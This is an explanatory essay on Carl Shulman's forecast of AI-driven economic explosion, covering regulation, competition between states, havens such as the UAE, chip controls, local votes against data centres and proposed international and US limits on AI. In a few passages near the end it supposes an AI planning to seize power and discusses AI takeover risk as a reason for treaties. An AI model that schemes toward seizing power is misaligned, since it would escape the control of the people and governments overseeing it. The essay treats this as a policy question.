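In this model, a legal duty to have people do a task has the same effect as AI being unable to do it. Licensing would also make it harder for people to move into the remaining jobs. If none of them could, and the number of judges, inspectors and other workers in reserved jobs stayed the same, output in the first example would rise tenfold instead of 100-fold, which would still be an enormous change. Shulman's reply therefore seems strong on how much richer the world could eventually become, but he says less about how long this would take. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that long delays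 are possible.

Economic models have not settled this. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, includes several bottlenecks but did not yet include rules that reserve jobs such as lawyer or judge for humans.

### How long regulation could last

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider rules that would restrict large training runs, make it harder to use copyrighted data, or ban AI from operating in courtrooms and hospitals without adequate human supervision. They think such rules are "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, because the economic and military benefits would give governments strong reasons to allow AI. They expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, than like the regulation of nuclear energy. Enforcing limits on AI would also require more and more surveillance as it became cheaper to train.

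Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is England's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took machines and drawings abroad anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that one country struggles to stop others from copying a valuable technology. It is weaker evidence about domestic permits, because a developer cannot hide a power station from the planning authority. Erdil and Besiroglu also ask whether regulation could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. Someone could agree that it probably could not and still expect it to delay faster growth by five or ten years.

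The economist Tyler Cowen expects slow institutions to limit how much AI raises economic growth. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, which would make the economy about 16% larger after thirty years than it would be without AI. He expects slow adoption in government and subsidised sectors, which already make up much of the economy. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of approval by the US Food and Drug Administration would become the limit. Cowen also argues that the weakest participant in a joint effort can determine how well it goes, and that humans will soon be the weakest participant when they work with AI. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes him as saying that other limits, such as energy, regulation and "institutional sluggishness",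 matter more as AI gets stronger.

Cowen says his argument doesn't depend on doubts about how capable AI will become, but it does depend on people remaining part of the work. Wiblin agreed in 2024 that managers were slow to work out how to use AI, but he thought this could change suddenly once AI could manage, because a company could then let AI decide how to bring AI into the business. Shulman called this point "very important". It is a good reply to Cowen where companies compete, because those that hand over more decisions can take business from those that don't. A permit office has no local competitor, and the law determines who runs it. Cowen's argument is therefore stronger for government than for most of the private economy, and the pressure on government would have to come from voters, businesses or rival states.

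Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the paper on legal services, expect AI to transform the economy and society "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they say AI has its effects when people deploy it, which gives companies and governments many chances to control what happens. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power are, and should be, outside the AI systems. Their view is partly a recommendation, so if governments decided the limits were too expensive, the forecast could fail even though the advice was good.

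*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that this does not make it like earlier technologies. Shulman would also expect limited effects while AI can do only some jobs, so slow adoption in the early years is not strong evidence against him. The evidence would be stronger if AI could do nearly all of an agency's work and the agency still took as long to decide as before.

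MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with much of Shulman's view. They think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, but expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit how well people make decisions in that time. To illustrate a tenfold acceleration, they imagine people living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think governments may not adopt AI in time unless they prepare. When they wrote in March 2025, American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. They suggest that governments revise or waive the rules that restrict access, agree on confidentiality terms with AI companies and start training staff early. Officials may also need time to learn which AI advice to trust. They think that at the speeds Shulman describes, having good AI advice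 even a few months earlier could be enormously useful.

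## Competition between states, and whether they could agree to slow down

If a government is slow to use AI, or refuses to let companies build, other governments may go ahead without it. Shulman expects the faster governments to put pressure on the slower ones, and his forecast depends on this pressure more than on anything else.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that developers already build cities very quickly in China and Dubai. Dubai is part of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a Gulf federation that has tried to diversify its economy beyond oil by offering businesses favourable conditions. Shulman thinks a government will do a lot to attract a company that would bring in huge revenue by local standards. He imagined the United States restricting AI-run construction and so forgoing incomes of $1 million or even $10 million per person. If the UAE could make its people a hundred times richer by allowing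 the construction, he thinks it would do so, and its success would encourage stricter countries to change their rules.

### How quickly a haven could pull ahead

Suppose two countries start with the same industrial output. One doubles its output every *d* months, while the other keeps its restrictions and stays the same size for *t* months. The first country's output is then larger by a factor of

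2 ^ (*t* / *d*)

| Doubling time | Lead after 1 year | Lead after 2 years | Lead after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times | 4,096 times |

A small haven would start far behind, however. The US economy is more than fifty times as large as the UAE's, so the UAE would need almost six doublings to match it, or nearly three years at one doubling every six months. Americans might envy Emirati incomes long before then, but the UAE would pose little military threat at first. China is a better example of military pressure, because it already manufactures more than the United States and would extend its lead from the first doubling. Shulman told Patel in 2023 that a major power left out of such an expansion would be "helpless" against one that had gone through it.

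Rivals might also try to stop a haven instead of copying it. Wiblin suggested that a bloc might regard it as almost a hostile act if another bloc's economy were about to become 10 or 100 times larger than its own. A small state would be easier to threaten than China. Shulman thinks waste heat would eventually limit industry on Earth, so other countries would have a legitimate interest in how far the haven expanded. He compares this to climate change and suggests that states might divide up quotas for emitting heat.

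### Whether a haven could get the chips

A haven could not start this expansion without advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC is the leading manufacturer, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most powerful chips. When Shulman spoke in 2024, the United States and some of its partners were already restricting exports of AI chips to several countries.

The UAE has dealt with this by working with the United States. The two countries are developing an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to The National's *UAE to launch new AI powered government model within two years* (2026). That is about the output of five large nuclear reactors. But the United States could put pressure on the project by withholding chips.

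A haven like the UAE seems useful for getting around local planning rules, but much less useful against a deliberate American policy of slowing AI down. If American towns refused to host data centres, the US government might welcome American companies building them in Abu Dhabi. But if it wanted to slow AI everywhere, it would have little reason to allow chip exports there. A haven might eventually make its own chips, but it would need imported ones to get started. China can act alone more easily because it subsidises a domestic chip industry, though it would also have to do without ASML's best machines if the restrictions held.

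### Reactors, crops and weapons

Shulman thinks the comparison between AI and nuclear power breaks down in two ways.

One difference between AI and nuclear power is that an AI-run economy could spread from wherever it began, while a few permissive countries could not capture most of the benefits of nuclear power. France gets a large share of its electricity from reactors at low cost. If other countries had done the same, they could have had slightly cheaper electricity and fewer deaths from air pollution. But France could not make electricity ten times more cheaply than fossil fuels and ship it around the world as hydrogen or liquid fuel.

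The other is that no country lost the Cold War because it had too few civilian reactors. Germany and Japan could turn against nuclear power after the Fukushima accident without risking their survival. But nothing else offered military power similar to that of nuclear weapons, so the major powers either built them or relied on allies that had them. Shulman thinks an automated economy would have some of the military appeal of nuclear weapons and far more economic value than nuclear power.

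He says much the same about genetically modified crops. A single country that allows them cannot deliver the benefits to everyone else, and politicians have much less to gain from them. He adds that opponents did not stop either technology completely, since many nuclear reactors are running and farmers plant modified crops in many fields.

The economic half of this comparison seems right. A data centre can serve customers on another continent, and robots can build more robots without any foreign government's approval. A strict country could refuse to import the haven's products, as some countries do with genetically modified crops, but that would not stop the haven from growing.

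The military half of the argument is less certain. North Korea is poor, but its nuclear weapons make a much richer country reluctant to attack it. A nuclear power that fell behind in AI would be helpless only if AI could defeat its deterrent. Shulman thinks this is possible, and told Patel that AI might find hidden missile submarines and the trucks that carry mobile weapons, so an attacker could destroy them first. He notes that in the First Gulf War, technology only a few decades ahead helped the coalition inflict hundreds of casualties for each one it suffered. But if submarines stayed hidden, a nuclear power could safely wait much longer than his argument implies.

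Most countries also never built nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and they might rely on it again while keeping their slow permitting. So if the comparison with weapons holds, the United States and China have strong reasons to loosen their rules, but many smaller countries might loosen theirs only for the money.

### Governments that are speeding up

The UAE announced on 14 April 2025 that it would use AI to write and revise laws, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). Under the plan, a database would combine laws with court judgments and information about public services, and AI would track each law's effects and suggest changes. The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* reports that the government expected to cut the time needed for legislation by up to 70%.

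It has since extended these plans to the rest of government. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* reports a target of using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of government sectors and operations within two years. Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026) describes a system of 32 AI assistants that the cabinet approved in September. They are to assess policies and laws, make recommendations and work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions.

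In late November the UAE government introduced FedAI (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). Ministries can use the platform to build and run AI agents on shared, secure infrastructure. Its first 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026).

This is close to what Shulman expects of a haven, but so far it is mostly targets. According to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), the lawmaking system was still under development in January, and the cabinet's secretary-general said authority must remain "firmly human". By then the government had already updated 90% of federal legislation, so it could change its laws quickly without the new system. Its Federal National Council advises on laws but cannot block them. A country whose parliament and courts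 can stop the government might gain much less from the same software.

The United States has loosened some rules too, and the White House describes AI as a race. In July 2025 it published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, and on the same day President Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The order told agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and offer federal land for them, but it does not override towns' planning rules.

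### Towns that vote no

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

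These votes are a real institutional obstacle, but they may only move construction elsewhere. A city that blocks housing makes homes scarcer for its own workers, who need to live nearby, whereas a data centre in Texas can serve customers in San Francisco. Companies need only enough willing places with land and electricity, and those places collect the tax revenue. The votes would matter more if whole states did the same or the remaining sites lacked power. They can also cause delay, because a company that loses a vote after a year's work on a site has to start again unless it was pursuing several sites at once.

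Shulman could reply that nobody is offering these towns a hundredfold rise in income, but a larger national gain might not change the vote by itself. A town that expects another town to accept the data centre can refuse it, avoid the noise and the demand for water, and still share in the benefits of AI. A company or government would have to pay the residents directly or take the decision away from them. Either seems more likely as the stakes rise, but taking the decision away could require a long political fight.

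### AI in the Iran war

Militaries have adopted AI faster. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, an AI-enabled system called Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The American software company Palantir makes Maven.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision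 and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

The war supports Shulman's view that armed forces will adopt AI when it helps them act faster, even while people disagree about how safe it is. It provides little evidence about whether AI would give one great power a decisive advantage over another, because the United States was already much stronger than Iran.

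### Why Shulman thinks a slowdown is possible

Shulman would prefer the transition to take years rather than months, and he does not rule out governments making that happen. Wiblin suggested that people who had become 10 or 100 times richer in a few years would have more to lose and might want their governments to slow down, and Shulman agreed that they might. He said that moving at full speed would be like having a British prime minister elected in 1800 still in office today because the next election had not come round. He had "reasonable hope" that countries would not go as fast as they could.

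Shulman doubted that governments would restrict growth severely. Voters would want cures for deadly diseases, and a government that slowed down for safety would worry about rivals that did not. But if the great powers could agree on limits that eased this worry, he thought the slowdown could be significant. He was willing to argue about whether the probability of such a slowdown was 10% or 90%. But he pointed out that a country can restrict nuclear power on its own, while holding back AI would require all the great powers to act together.

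Shulman sees room for a deal because each bloc would probably dislike being at its rival's mercy more than it would enjoy having its rival at its own. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 points to a bloc, losing costs it 30, and a deal leaves it where it is. With an even chance of winning, racing is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10

Both blocs should then prefer the deal, and any risk of an AI takeover strengthens the case for it. But a bloc that is 80% sure of winning expects to gain 2 points from racing and may refuse. This suggests a deal is easier to reach before either bloc has a clear lead.

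Shulman told Patel that if experiments showed an AI planning to seize power, each government would have more reason to cooperate and to believe that the others would too. He feared that without such evidence, officials who cared only about staying ahead of other countries would promote experts who dismissed the risk. An agreement might also weaken as safety improved, because a government might treat a 1% risk of catastrophe as zero and start racing again.

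Governments would also need ways to check that others were keeping to the agreement. Setting up chip tracking would take years, and Shulman expects negotiating treaties and working out how to enforce them to take more time. Inspecting the AI itself may be difficult, because the leading country may not want to hand over a model that gives it much of its bargaining power. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggests that a country with weaker AI could use its own AI to cross-examine the leader's and check its arguments step by step, since checking an argument is often easier than finding one.

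The blocs may be most willing to bargain while the outcome is uncertain, but most convinced of the danger once AI is improving too fast for them to build a tracking system. Preparing early would help, even if the limits took effect later.

Shulman's preferred outcome is an international deal that controls the pace of progress around the time AI fully automates AI research. His second choice is a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two. He thinks a close race between companies would be worst. He did not support the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, partly because the least worried companies or countries would gain influence if only the most worried stopped. He said he might see a binding agreement among all the great powers differently.

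### Agreements and bills so far

The agreements reached by the end of 2026 fall well short of this. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

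Sharing information about incidents could produce some of the evidence that Shulman thinks governments need. But without the United States and China, the Paris Call does nothing to reduce the military fear that he considers the main obstacle.

The US Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

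The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to what Shulman wants. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. An American law could not bind China, but it could prevent a close race between American companies and would give the government a way to carry out its side of an international deal.

Most of the draft law's measures would take 18 months to start. If AI capabilities were doubling every three months, they would double six times in that period, so Congress would have to pass such a law well before the rapid growth began.
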